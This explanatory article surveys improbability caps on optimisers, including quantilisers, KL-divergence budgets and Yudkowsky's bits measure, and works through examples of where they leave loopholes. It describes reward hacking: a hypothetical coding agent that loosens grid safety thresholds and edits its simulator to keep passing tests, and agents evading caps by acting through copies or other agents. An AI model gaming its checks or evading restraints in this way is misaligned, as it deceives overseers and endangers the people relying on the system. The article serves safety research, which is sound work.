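# Loopholes in improbability caps on optimiser outputs

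## What an improbability cap limits, and why anyone would want one

An improbability cap is a rule that limits how far an optimiser may depart from ordinary behaviour. An optimiser is any system that searches through possible actions or plans for the one that scores highest on some measure. Ordinary behaviour is whatever a trusted source, such as a careful human worker or a model trained to copy one, would have done in the same position. The optimiser may do better than that source, but it may not take actions or cause results that the source would almost never have produced.

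The idea comes from AI safety research, and one version of it is in everyday use. Developers who train a language model to score well on a learned measure of quality commonly penalise it for drifting from the model they started with. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) call a fixed budget for such drift the "consensus recipe" of recent work in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Some caps also have mathematical guarantees, but an extreme outcome can still follow when an optimiser stays within its cap. The seven cases below differ mainly in how that happens.

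### Why the top of the scale is dangerous

Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they give the optimiser a proxy, a score that only approximates it. The proxy might be a count of software tests passed or a model fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy rewards few outages and good results on periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. Then it edits the simulator, and it keeps passing the tests. Its score rises, but the grid is now much closer to a catastrophic blackout. The danger grows as the system gets better at its work. An agent acting at random would have been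 fairly harmless in the same job, because it takes some skill to get any change to the code accepted.

This general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, describes four mechanisms behind it. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get a somewhat worse team than their height suggested, because height is an imperfect guide to ability and the coach has selected on it. Someone who carries an umbrella to make it rain has mistaken a correlation for a cause. Sometimes other agents manipulate the measure on purpose. Improbability caps address the remaining mechanism, extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes the system out of the range where the proxy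 and the goal were correlated.

That range is limited because the designers checked the proxy on ordinary cases, which were the cases they had. Options with extreme scores are rare, so the check included hardly any of them. An option can reach an extreme score by being extremely good or by exploiting an error in the score, and a search through enough options will find both kinds. Weak optimisation doesn't reveal this problem because it never reaches such extreme scores.

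Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, describes a language model with three possible answers. Before optimisation, the model gives two reasonable answers 49% of the time each and a third, the "hack", 2% of the time. The true acceptability of the three answers is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. On the model's ordinary output, the proxy tracks acceptability closely, with a correlation of about 0.88 (own calculation; Gans states only that it is positive). As optimisation against the proxy gets stronger, the model eventually gives the hack every time, and average acceptability falls from 0.743 to 0.4.

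Gentle optimisation of the same proxy helps, though. Gans's formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/constant), so a smaller constant means harder optimisation. With the constant at 0.05, average acceptability rises to about 0.86 (own calculation). Most of the probability has moved from the mediocre answer to the good one, and the hack still appears only about 5% of the time.

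Real language models show a similar rise and fall. In the best-known experiment, published in 2022, Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. According to Aouad and colleagues' summary, true quality first rose with the square root of the model's divergence from its starting point, then stalled or declined past a certain divergence.

How bad the decline is depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found that when the gap between measure and goal follows a normal distribution, the correlation between them fades only very slowly as selection gets stricter. When the gap follows a power law, under which huge errors are much less rare, the correlation can turn negative, so that raising the score lowers the goal. In such heavy-tailed cases, even a proxy with an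 overall correlation of 0.9 can become counterproductive once selection is stricter than roughly the top half of candidates. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses the term "benign Goodhart" for the opposite case, in which the goal has a heavier tail than the error and hard optimisation keeps improving the goal.

A cap is not worth having if you know that the errors are small and well behaved, because you can then maximise without one. But the shape of the error distribution's tail is hard to learn from the few cases that lie in it, and a cap is a way to act sensibly without that knowledge.

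### A thousand plans

Suppose an optimiser must choose one of 1,000 plans. The trusted source would pick each plan with a probability of one in a thousand. One plan is a disaster, but an error in the proxy gives it the highest score.

A maximiser always takes the top-scoring option, so it is certain to pick the disaster. This raises the disaster's probability from 0.001 to 1, a thousandfold increase. Such increases are usually measured in bits of optimisation, the unit also used in Eliezer Yudkowsky's measure of how improbable an outcome is. His measure is the base-two logarithm of one over the baseline probability of doing at least as well. The trusted source had a one in a thousand chance of matching the maximiser's score, so the outcome measures about 10 bits.

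A quantiliser ranks the plans by the proxy, keeps only the top fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random. With *q* = 0.1 it keeps 100 plans, including the disaster, which therefore has a 1% chance of being picked. This is the highest its chance can be, since it would be zero if the disaster had scored too low to make the top 100. The quantiliser still scores well on the proxy, with its average pick at about the 95th percentile, compared with about the 50th for the trusted source.

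Demski and Garrabrant compare this to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely fine, but a search for the most extreme apple might end at the rotten one. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt and colleagues prove something similar for an agent whose reward signal is wrong in some states. If those states are a small enough fraction of the whole, an agent that settles in a state chosen at random from those with a high observed reward has an average shortfall close to zero.

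The baseline in the example is the probability distribution that gives each plan its one chance in a thousand. Write *b*(*a*) for the baseline probability of plan *a*, and *p*(*a*) for the probability with which the optimiser picks it. A ratio cap is a rule that no plan may become more than *k* times likelier than under the baseline:

*p*(*a*) ≤ *k* · *b*(*a*), for every plan *a*.

The quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 satisfies a ratio cap of 10, because the probability of each plan it keeps rises from 0.001 to 0.01 and the probability of every other plan falls to zero. In general, the cap *k* is 1/*q*. A ratio cap bounds the harm even if nobody knows which plan is harmful. *New paper*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Jessica Taylor wrote the original paper on quantilisers, explains that the 0.1-quantiliser's average damage is at most ten times the trusted source's.

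KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the departure from the baseline by an average. For each plan, take the logarithm of how much likelier the optimiser makes it. Then average these logarithms, weighting each plan by how often the optimiser picks it:

KL(*p* ‖ *b*) = Σ *p*(*a*) · ln( *p*(*a*) / *b*(*a*) ), summed over all plans *a*.

Every plan the quantiliser picks is ten times more likely than before, so its divergence is ln 10, or 2.30 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). The maximiser's is ln 1,000, or 6.91 nats. A KL budget caps this divergence at some limit *K*. Aouad and colleagues write the standard training problem for language models in this form, maximising the expected proxy score while keeping the average divergence from the starting model to at most *K*.

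A ratio cap of 10 and a KL budget of 2.30 nats are different rules, even though 2.30 is the natural log of 10. An agent with that KL budget could use all of it to make the disaster more likely, while keeping the other 999 plans equally likely. It would then pick the disaster about 43% of the time.

| Who chooses | Chance of the disaster | Disaster's chance relative to baseline | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
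| Trusted source | 0.1% | 1 | 0 nats |
| Quantiliser, *q* = 0.1 | 1% | 10 | 2.30 nats |
| Agent that spends a 2.30-nat budget on the disaster | about 43% | about 430 | 2.30 nats |
| Maximiser | 100% | 1,000 | 6.91 nats |

The cap limits good plans too. This is easy to miss in the example because the top plan is a disaster, but the quantiliser would also have picked it 1% of the time if it had been brilliant. The rule depends only on probabilities, and a brilliant plan may be just as improbable as a terrible one. Marklund and colleagues concede that holding a system near its baseline also limits the good it can do.

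They do prove that some middle setting can be worthwhile, which they call Goldilocks' law. For any limit on how much information a proxy may carry about the designers' goals, however small, some proxy within that limit does better on average than the baseline when pursued under a suitably strong KL penalty. The theorem needs the mild condition that some of the baseline's policies can turn out better than others, and it does not determine how strong the penalty should be. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how, in practice, a strict penalty ties the system to the quality of its reference behaviour, while a loose one lets it exploit the proxy's mistakes.

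In a simplified model, Aouad and colleagues find that the right divergence budget grows with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons the proxy is based on, so squaring that number only about doubles the budget.

### Four choices that every cap must make

Anyone who writes down a cap has to choose what it measures, what baseline it uses, what period it covers, and whose actions count. The example of the 1,000 plans left all four choices implicit. Each of the later cases depends on one of them.

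A cap can apply to the choice of a plan, as in the example, or to results. An ordinary act can have a very improbable result, as when someone buys a lottery ticket and wins the jackpot. A cap on acts allows the purchase whether or not the ticket wins. A cap on results requires a forecast of what would have happened otherwise, which is much harder to produce than a list of plans. A cap can also bound either every ratio or an average, and in the table that choice made the difference between 1% and 43%.

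The baseline matters at least as much. The disaster had a probability of 0.1% under the baseline. If that had been 5%, a ratio cap of 10 would have allowed 50%. The protection therefore depends on a baseline under which disasters really are rare, and Demski and Garrabrant ask where such a trusted distribution would come from but don't offer an answer. MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them. Somebody must still estimate those likelihoods, and the estimates have to be good for actions that people almost never take.

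The optimiser in the example chose only once. If it chooses three times in a row, with a fresh ratio cap of 10 on each choice, it can make one particular sequence of choices 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times likelier than under the baseline, which matches the maximiser's figure, without breaking the cap at any step. A designer can apply the cap to each step, to an episode (a stretch of activity after which the agent's score, and often its cap, resets) or to everything the system ever does. A cap of the same size leaves less room for useful work at each step if it covers a longer stretch.

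Last, a cap on what one system does may not cover what others do on its behalf. *Extinction Risks from AI*, by Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, presents an argument that a powerful agent could get round restrictions by acting through people, organisations, tools or copies of itself, though the paper takes no position on the argument's conclusion. Demski and Garrabrant raise the related concern that quantilisers have no special reason to build other agents that also quantilise. MIRI is more hopeful, arguing that a quantiliser will seldom hand decisions to a maximiser if doing so would be bizarre under the baseline. That reply works only if the trusted source behind the baseline would seldom do it either, so a baseline drawn from people who constantly delegate to software gives much weaker protection.

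## A cap on how improbable the outcome may be

A cap on results, unlike a cap on plans, needs a way to measure how improbable a result is. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed a measure in bits in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He meant it to quantify how strongly a mind or other process had steered the world towards its preferences, not to serve as a safety rule.

### From a ranking to a number of bits

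The calculation ranks every possible outcome from worst to best by the optimiser's preferences, then finds what share of all outcomes rank at least as high as the one that happened. The measure is that share converted to bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of this and later proposals, gives an example with eight outcomes. Two of them rank at least as high as the second best, including the second best itself, so the share is 2/8 and the measure is 2 bits. The best outcome would measure 3 bits and the worst would measure zero.

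Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because the shares quickly become tiny. Someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's, and a one-in-a-trillion chance is only about 40 bits.

Simple counting works if all outcomes are equally likely. If they aren't, Yudkowsky allows each outcome to be weighted by how likely it is "in the absence of optimization". *Towards Measures of Optimisation* takes these weights from a default distribution, which describes what would happen if the optimiser did nothing or took some standard action. The share of outcomes that are at least as good then becomes the probability of doing at least as well by default, as in the example of the thousand plans.

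A 20-bit cap forbids any result that the baseline would equal or beat less than once in 1,048,576 tries. Among actual safety proposals, Stuart Armstrong's "reduced impact" is the closest to such a cap. *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie* describes it as an elaborate way to limit the optimisation power an AI can exert on the world. It is meant to stop the AI from making the world look too different from how it already looks.

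A cap on results depends only on the final outcome, so an optimiser can't get around it by reaching an improbable result through many ordinary steps. But Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate the exact improbability for most real problems, and he treats the measure as an ideal to approximate. That is good enough for a theory of intelligence, but a cap needs a number that someone can check. At 20 bits, the baseline forecast has to be accurate about events that happen roughly once in a million runs.

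### Every exact outcome is improbable

Suppose that each day of a 30-day month independently has an even chance of rain. There are 2³⁰ possible patterns of wet and dry days, about a billion, and all are equally likely, so whichever pattern occurs is a 30-bit event. A 20-bit cap on exact patterns would rule out every possible month, even for a system that did nothing.

Yudkowsky's ranking avoids this by grouping outcomes together, since it measures only how often the baseline does at least as well. The difficulty is then choosing the ranking. For a month with 15 rainy days in a row and 15 dry days, the table gives the measure under three ways of comparing months (own calculation).

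| Basis of comparison | Chance of a month at least as extreme | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Exact daily pattern | 1 in 1,073,741,824 | 30 bits |
| Number of rainy days | about 57% | 0.8 bits |
| Longest run of rainy days | about 1 in 3,855 | 11.9 bits |

A 10-bit cap would allow this month if it applied to the number of rainy days, but block it if it applied to the longest wet spell. If the danger is a dam that bursts after two weeks of continuous rain, the wet spell is the right measure, but someone has to know about the dam to choose that measure.

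Yudkowsky discusses a closely related problem. If 30 coin flips produce a random-looking string, how can anyone tell that no mind wanted exactly that string? He answers that a claim about what a mind wants is justified only if it shortens the total description of what happens. Naming one random-looking string as the goal takes 30 bits and saves 30 bits, so the description gets no shorter. If the flips all land heads, naming "all heads" as the goal takes only a few bits and saves the same 30.

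That test is sensible for detecting an optimiser but less useful for restraining one, because it ranks outcomes by what the optimiser wants. Suppose a system runs a reservoir, and its proxy is the amount of electricity sold. One month it sells an amount that the usual operators would match in half of all months, which is 1 bit. To do so, it floods a village, which would happen under the usual operators once in a billion months. The month still measures 1 bit because the test ranks it only by electricity sold.

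Yudkowsky's own account of optimisation explains why this can happen. He describes it as moving disorder from things the optimiser cares about to things it doesn't. In his example, the disorder leaves as a photon of waste heat, which harms nobody. But an optimiser with a faulty proxy may not care about the village either, and could move the disorder there.

A designer could rank outcomes by harm instead, but this requires a list of possible harms in order of seriousness, and designers turn to caps because they don't have one. They could also apply the cap to many rankings, hoping that the flood would exceed the cap on at least one. But with a million unrelated rankings, an ordinary month would, on average, exceed a 20-bit cap on about one of them (own calculation).

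The ranking also has to apply at some particular time. *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (2024) points out that the time horizon is a free choice, with no obvious natural value. If a task has a last step, one can judge the state of the world then. If it goes on indefinitely, one has to combine the ranks of many moments, and a ranking alone gives no numbers to average, so the only options are choices such as the best, worst or median moment. A cap applied only on the last day of the month would miss a flood that had drained away by then.

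### Disasters that cost only a few bits

Even with a good ranking and a fixed date, the measure does not reflect how much harm an outcome would do. If a disaster already has a 1% chance under the baseline and ranks at the top of the proxy, making it certain uses log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. A disaster with a 10% chance uses 3.3 bits. Under a 20-bit cap, an optimiser could guarantee any top-ranked disaster with a baseline chance of at least about one in a million.

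Yudkowsky himself gives an extreme example, for a different purpose. A single switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing it into either position takes one bit.

A 6-bit cap would block the 1% disaster, but it would also block every good result that the baseline would match less than once in 64 tries. Entering the correct six-digit code for a lock, for example, counts as about 20 bits compared with typing at random, regardless of what is behind the door. Many useful tasks are less probable than many terrible events.

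The measure doesn't reflect how hard an outcome is to achieve either. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two adjacent buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. They are equally easy to press, but pressing the first scores vastly higher.

The measure also doesn't distinguish an optimiser's work from luck. The 1% disaster measures 6.64 bits whether it happens by chance or a machine arranges it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post similarly argues that if every optimiser in the running would have achieved at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence that no optimiser was involved, even though chance alone would produce something that good only once in 1,024 tries. To tell whether an optimiser was responsible, one has to compare how likely the result is with the optimiser and without it.

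A cap that works in advance must therefore use forecasts. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* defines an action's optimisation power as the average number of bits over the outcomes it might lead to. This average can be low even when one possible outcome is extreme. For example, an action with a 1% chance of a 2,000-bit outcome and a 99% chance of a zero-bit outcome averages 20 bits (own calculation). Yudkowsky mentions another option, measuring how improbably good a plan's expected results are among all possible plans, which would again cap choices rather than results.

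### Improbable to whom?

An outcome's probability depends on who is forecasting it, and a better forecaster is surprised less often. *Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* gives the example of an asteroid collision, which is hard to call a low-probability event when astronomers can predict the asteroid's path years ahead. The post also gives the example of Elon Musk, whom many people would call a powerful optimiser, although a good enough predictor wouldn't have been surprised by the success of Tesla and SpaceX.

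A cap on improbability would fail if it relied on the optimiser's own forecasts. A system that expects its plan to succeed with a probability of 99% would rate that success at about 0.01 bits of improbability (own calculation). A more competent system would get a lower figure, so the cap would restrain only the clumsy ones.

Ordinary human judgement has the same weakness. Yudkowsky notes that people give little credit for solutions that seem obvious to them, even ones a chimpanzee would never find, because an obvious solution feels probable. He also gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its programmers can regard all its good moves as the product of writing the program once, but the program runs a new search in each game. A cap could count the bits once or in every game, and the totals would be very different.

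The standard reply is that the baseline must describe a world without the optimiser. Commenters on *Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* argue that the asteroid does change things in this sense, because there would have been no collision without it. Yudkowsky's post already requires this comparison, since he asks how surprising an event would be if no optimisation processes were around. A system that foresees its own success therefore escapes the measure only if someone replaces his baseline with the system's complete forecast.

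I would be easy to stop there, but a world without the optimiser is hard to describe.

One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* thinks that finding the right default distribution is "the entire problem, basically". For example, to compare how likely a taco is to appear in the desert and in Berkeley when nobody is trying to get one, we have to decide which features of the world to hold fixed.

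Deleting the system can also give the wrong answer. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan imagines playing Go fairly well, unaware that the champion Shin Jinseo is standing behind him. If Filan starts to play badly, or vanishes, Shin will take over and play better. Removing Filan makes a win for his side more likely, although he is clearly trying to win.

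If Shin would win 99% of the time in a world without Filan, a win by Filan measures only about 0.01 bits against that world (own calculation). The same arithmetic applies to harm. If a company runs ten copies of a system, and any of the other nine would have caused the same disaster, no single copy has done anything improbable. The designer can remove all ten from the baseline, but must know which systems belong in the group.

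A commenter replies to Filan that someone who only cared about his side winning should let Shin play, so Filan's play is poor optimisation for that goal. He may be optimising for something else, such as winning by himself. The definition may therefore still work as a way to identify goals, but this doesn't help a cap, which has to limit the damage whatever the goal was.

*Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* suggests a more definite baseline, obtained by replacing the system with a reference agent, perhaps one that always does nothing, and working out the probability of each state of the world at each moment. This removes the system's knowledge of its own plans from the forecast and makes the counterfactual precise enough to compute in a small model. The result still depends on which reference agent the designer picks.

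### Measures that count the stakes

A ranking gives the order of outcomes but not how much better one is than the next. *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* compares two agents. One achieves the best outcome half the time and the third best half the time. The other achieves the second best 99% of the time and the fourth best 1% of the time. Which agent does better depends on how far apart the outcomes are. If the fourth best is a catastrophe, the 1% chance of it may outweigh every other difference between the agents.

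*Towards Measures of Optimisation* discusses two measures that use utilities, which are numerical values for outcomes, instead of ranks. The first calculates how much better the baseline does on average than the worst possible outcome. It then finds the share of this advantage that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, and converts that share to bits as before.

The second comes from John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher. He turns utilities into a probability distribution in which each extra unit of utility makes an outcome twice as likely. Maximising expected utility is then the same as minimising the average number of bits needed to describe the outcome using that distribution. The average number of bits that one action saves over another equals its extra expected utility.

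A small example with 100 equally likely outcomes tests both measures as caps. Ninety-eight outcomes are ordinary and score 1 on the proxy, one scores 0, and one is a disaster that scores 1,000 because of an error. The table shows the value of each measure when the disaster is made certain (own calculation).

| Measure | Cost of the disaster |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's ranking | 6.64 bits |
| Share of the baseline's advantage | 0.13 bits |
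| The same, with an impossible outcome added at −1,000,000 | 6.64 bits |
| Wentworth's measure, gain over the baseline | 989 bits |
| The same, with every score doubled | 1,978 bits |

The share-based measure makes the problem of an easily reached disaster worse. The disaster's huge score accounts for most of the baseline's average, so reaching it looks unremarkable. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* also points out that the figure depends on the worst outcome in the list, even if that outcome can never happen. According to the post, adding a terrible but impossible outcome can make the figure arbitrarily low. In this example the figure rises instead, and approaches Yudkowsky's original number if the added outcome is bad enough. A change in either direction is a problem, because adding an impossible outcome shouldn't change a cap.

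Wentworth's measure does respond to stakes, and it doesn't require a judgement about which exact outcomes are surprising. But its units are arbitrary. Doubling every utility would leave the preferences unchanged but make a 20-bit cap twice as strict. The cap also now limits how much score the system may gain, rather than how improbable the outcome may be. A disaster that scored 12 instead of 1,000 would count as about 11 bits and pass. If the designers had utilities that scored disasters correctly, they could maximise those and would not need a cap.

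To the extent that anyone can specify the default distribution, it deals with the predictor problem, which neither measure does. It works equally well with Yudkowsky's ranking. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* leaves the search for a better measure open.

### A floor on the probabilities a system considers

The one-in-a-million figure also appears in "corrigibility at some small length", a list of design principles for a deliberately limited AI, written as part of a work of online fiction. Corrigibility is an AI's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. One principle is that the system should score outcomes between 0 and 1 and should not reason about possibilities less likely than 0.0001%. If a possibility below that floor still seems important enough to affect the plan, the system should stop and raise an error.

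The principle targets plans that make sense only because of extremely unlikely events, including events the plans are supposed to prevent. Such a plan is a sign that something has gone wrong. For example, a machine told to fill a cauldron might flood the workshop to guard against a one-in-a-billion chance that the cauldron only looks full. With the floor in place, the machine ignores that chance.

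A one-in-a-million floor on the possibilities a system reasons about equals 19.9 bits, almost the same as a 20-bit cap on the results it causes, but the two rules restrict different things. Suppose a system plans to cause something that would otherwise have a one-in-a-trillion chance, and expects to succeed 99% of the time. Every probability in its plan may be well above the floor, but the result is a 40-bit event. Conversely, the cap would let a system act on a one-in-a-billion risk, as long as the action had an ordinary result.

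The floor also has a grouping problem. A 1% risk of fire is well above the floor, but if the system divides that risk into 20,000 equally likely ways for a fire to start, each has a probability of 0.00005% and falls below it (own calculation). A system that checked them one at a time would ignore a danger it ought to consider.

Another principle on the same list is closer to an improbability cap. Under this principle, the system should choose solutions that are unsurprising by its own probability distribution, and prefer an ordinary banana to a genetically engineered one if the ordinary one will do. It should not look for the least surprising solution, since a solution at that extreme may be strange in some other way. Like a ratio cap, this principle restricts which solution the system picks, and the system doesn't have to forecast how improbable the final result will be.

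## A cap on a single choice: the quantiliser

The quantiliser also caps choices instead of results. Jessica Taylor described it in 2016 as an alternative to maximising expected utility. MIRI illustrates her worry about such maximising with a system that is told to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. Taylor proved a limit on the harm a quantiliser can do, and that no other rule does better under certain assumptions. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates and extends her theorems and tests the method on three simulated tasks.

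### How the draw works

In the thousand-plan example, the baseline gave every plan the same probability. Real baselines are uneven, so the general definition counts probability instead of plans. The quantiliser ranks the actions by the proxy and adds up their baseline probabilities from the top until the total reaches *q*. If the last action would take the total past *q*, the quantiliser keeps only enough of its probability to reach *q*. It then divides the kept probabilities by *q* so that they add up to 1, and draws one action from the resulting distribution.

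Suppose a delivery firm uses such a system to decide how to run each round. The baseline is what the firm's dispatchers do, and the proxy is the money saved per round. Each action also has an average harm, which the proxy leaves out. The figures in this example were calculated for this report.

| Action | How often dispatchers choose it | Saving (the proxy) | Hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual route | 40% | £0 | £0 |
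| Group nearby stops | 30% | £10 | £0 |
| Start before dawn | 20% | £20 | £1 |
| Use the new road | 9% | £30 | £0 |
| Skip the brake check | 1% | £60 | £100 |

With *q* = 0.25, the quantiliser keeps the full 1% for skipping the brake check and 9% for the new road, but only 15 of the 20 percentage points for starting before dawn. Dividing each by 0.25 gives probabilities of 4%, 36% and 60%.

### The limit on hidden cost

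The proof that this obeys a ratio cap is short. An action above the cut has exactly 1/*q* times its baseline probability, the action at the cut has at most that, and every action below the cut has zero. So, for every action *a*,

*p*(*a*) ≤ *b*(*a*) / *q*.

Now let *c*(*a*) be the hidden cost of action *a*, and assume it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

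Σ *p*(*a*) · *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) · Σ *b*(*a*) · *c*(*a*).

The left side is the quantiliser's average hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the baseline's. The dispatchers' average hidden cost is £1.20 a round, so a quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 can't average more than £12 a round.

| *q* | Average saving | Average hidden cost | Limit on hidden cost | Saving minus hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
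| 1 (copies the dispatchers) | £10.30 | £1.20 | £1.20 | £9.10 |
| 0.5 | £18.60 | £2.40 | £2.40 | £16.20 |
| 0.25 | £25.20 | £4.60 | £4.80 | £20.60 |
| 0.1 | £33.00 | £10.00 | £12.00 | £23.00 |
| 0.05 | £36.00 | £20.00 | £24.00 | £16.00 |
| 0.01 | £60.00 | £100.00 | £120.00 | −£40.00 |

The quantiliser has to draw its action at random. Always picking a fixed action that is good but not extreme, such as the 50th best of the thousand plans, would raise that plan's probability from 0.001 to 1. If that plan happened to be the harmful one, the average hidden harm would be 1,000 times the baseline's. Carey points out that the problem is worse when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. Each exact action then has a baseline probability of zero, so there is no limit on the harm from a rule that settles on one of them. This includes rules that maximise a weighted sum of the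 proxy and similarity to the demonstrations, a common way to combine the two.

Randomness helps because a search for high scores finds the proxy's errors far more often than random choice would. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* compares this to Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is usually fast but very slow on certain inputs. Shuffling the input first protects against someone who deliberately supplies those inputs, but makes no difference if the inputs were already random.

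### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Taylor's optimality theorem applies to designers who know only that the hidden cost is never negative and that it averages at most *k* under the baseline. An action may therefore be worse than its score suggests, but not better. The designers want the highest possible proxy score for a given limit on the worst-case hidden cost.

For any rule for choosing actions, let *t* be the largest factor by which it raises an action's probability above the baseline. The designers can't rule out that this action carries all the hidden cost. If its baseline probability is *b*, its cost could be as high as *k*/*b*, which still averages *k* under the baseline. The rule picks it with probability *t* · *b*, so the rule's average hidden cost would be *t* · *k*. The worst case therefore depends only on the largest factor, and to keep it to *k*/*q*, a rule must not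 raise any action's probability by a factor of more than 1/*q*.

Within that restriction, a quantiliser gets the highest average score by multiplying the probabilities of the best-scoring actions by the full 1/*q* and dropping the rest. In the delivery example, any rule with a worst-case hidden cost of £12 saves at most £33 a round on average. If a rule may take actions the dispatchers never take, its hidden cost has no worst-case limit, because the baseline average contains no information about those actions.

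A commenter on Jeremy Gillen's 2023 post *soft optimization makes the value target bigger* observes that almost any method of restraining an optimiser is optimal for some worst-case problem. The quantiliser's optimality therefore matters only if designers face the problem it is optimal for, and that depends mostly on the assumption that hidden costs are never negative.

Carey works out what happens without that assumption. If actions can be better than their scores by up to an amount *c*, the limit on the quantiliser's average hidden cost rises from *k*/*q* to

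*k*/*q* + *c* · (1 − *q*)/*q*.

With *k* = £1.20, *q* = 0.1 and *c* = £5, the bound on expected hidden cost rises from £12 to £57, because hidden benefits can offset a larger harm in the baseline average. Suppose 99% of the dispatchers' rounds bring an unrecorded benefit of £5, perhaps because drivers report broken street lights, and the other 1% do £615 of harm. The average hidden cost is still £1.20. A quantiliser that picks the harmful rounds 10% of the time has an expected loss of £61.50 from them and an expected gain of only £4.50 from the others, a net loss of £57.

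If neither hidden benefits nor hidden harms have an upper limit, only exact copying of the baseline guarantees anything. If only the harms are limited, either copying or outright maximising gives the best guarantee, depending on the numbers. In the delivery example, with hidden harm of at most £20, a maximiser is sure of at least £40 a round, compared with £9.10 for copying. With hidden harm of up to £100, the maximiser could lose £40 a round, so copying is the better choice.

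The quantiliser is therefore the right tool when the proxy overstates how good actions are. That is plausible for a narrow job with a well-understood measure of success, but less so for open-ended work, where people do many useful things that nobody thought to score.

### Best-of-N sampling

Language-model developers already use something close to a quantiliser. In best-of-*N* sampling, a model produces *N* answers to the same question, a scoring model ranks them, and the user sees only the top one. The baseline is the answering model's ordinary behaviour.

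Picking one of *N* samples obeys a ratio cap of *N*. An answer can only be picked if it turns up among the *N* samples, and the chance of that is at most *N* times its chance of turning up in a single sample. So the average hidden cost is at most *N* times the baseline's. This holds for any rule that picks one of the *N* samples, however bad its scores are.

Best-of-10 and a quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 have the same cap, but the quantiliser scores higher on average. In the delivery example, best-of-10 skips the brake check 9.6% of the time and the quantiliser 10%, but best-of-10 saves only £29.10 on average instead of £33, because it spreads its other choices over more of the mediocre actions. When there are many actions, best-of-10 averages about the 91st percentile of the baseline and the quantiliser the 95th. Reaching the 95th would take best-of-19, which has a cap of 19 (own calculation).

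A developer can close most of the gap by drawing 100 samples and picking one of the top ten at random. Each of the top ten has a one in ten chance of being picked, so the cap is 100/10 = 10, and the average is again close to the 95th percentile (own calculation). This takes ten times as much computation as best-of-10.

### Experiments with quantilisers

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* ran an early test in 2017 on a grid of 25 tiles. At each step, an agent received a reward of 0.1 on an ordinary tile or 0.9 on one of the one, two or four "goal" tiles. One corrupt tile appeared to give 1, but its true reward was 0. The quantilising agent explored the grid, picked at random from the tiles whose apparent reward was above a threshold, and stayed there. The paper compared it with Q-learning, a standard method for learning which actions bring the most reward, and with a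 version of Q-learning that picks lower-valued actions more often. The table shows the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
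| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning found the corrupt tile and stayed there. The quantilising agent usually did much better, but its results varied a lot because runs that settled on the corrupt tile earned almost nothing. The figures for a single goal tile are odd, because no tile has an apparent reward between 0.1 and 0.9. All three thresholds should therefore select the same tiles, and an even draw between one goal tile and one corrupt tile should average 0.45 (own calculation). The implemented agent seems to have differed from its definition.

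The paper's bound on the average shortfall is more encouraging, at about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt. But this assumes that good states are plentiful and that the agent can stay in any state it chooses. When it has to keep moving, it must choose between policies, which are complete rules for how to act. Many different policies may get their reward from the same corrupt state, and choosing randomly among those gives no protection. The paper defines a version that requires the policies to get their reward from different states, but describes it as unsuitable for practical use.

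Carey moved closer to real tasks by changing the reward in three standard test environments. In Mountain Car, a car in a valley should reach a finish line on the right-hand hill as fast as possible, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right at each moment. In Hopper, a one-legged robot should stay upright and move forward, but the proxy rewarded it for how far it leaned forward at the ankle. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's own score, and the true measure was that score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it can bounce and score indefinitely.

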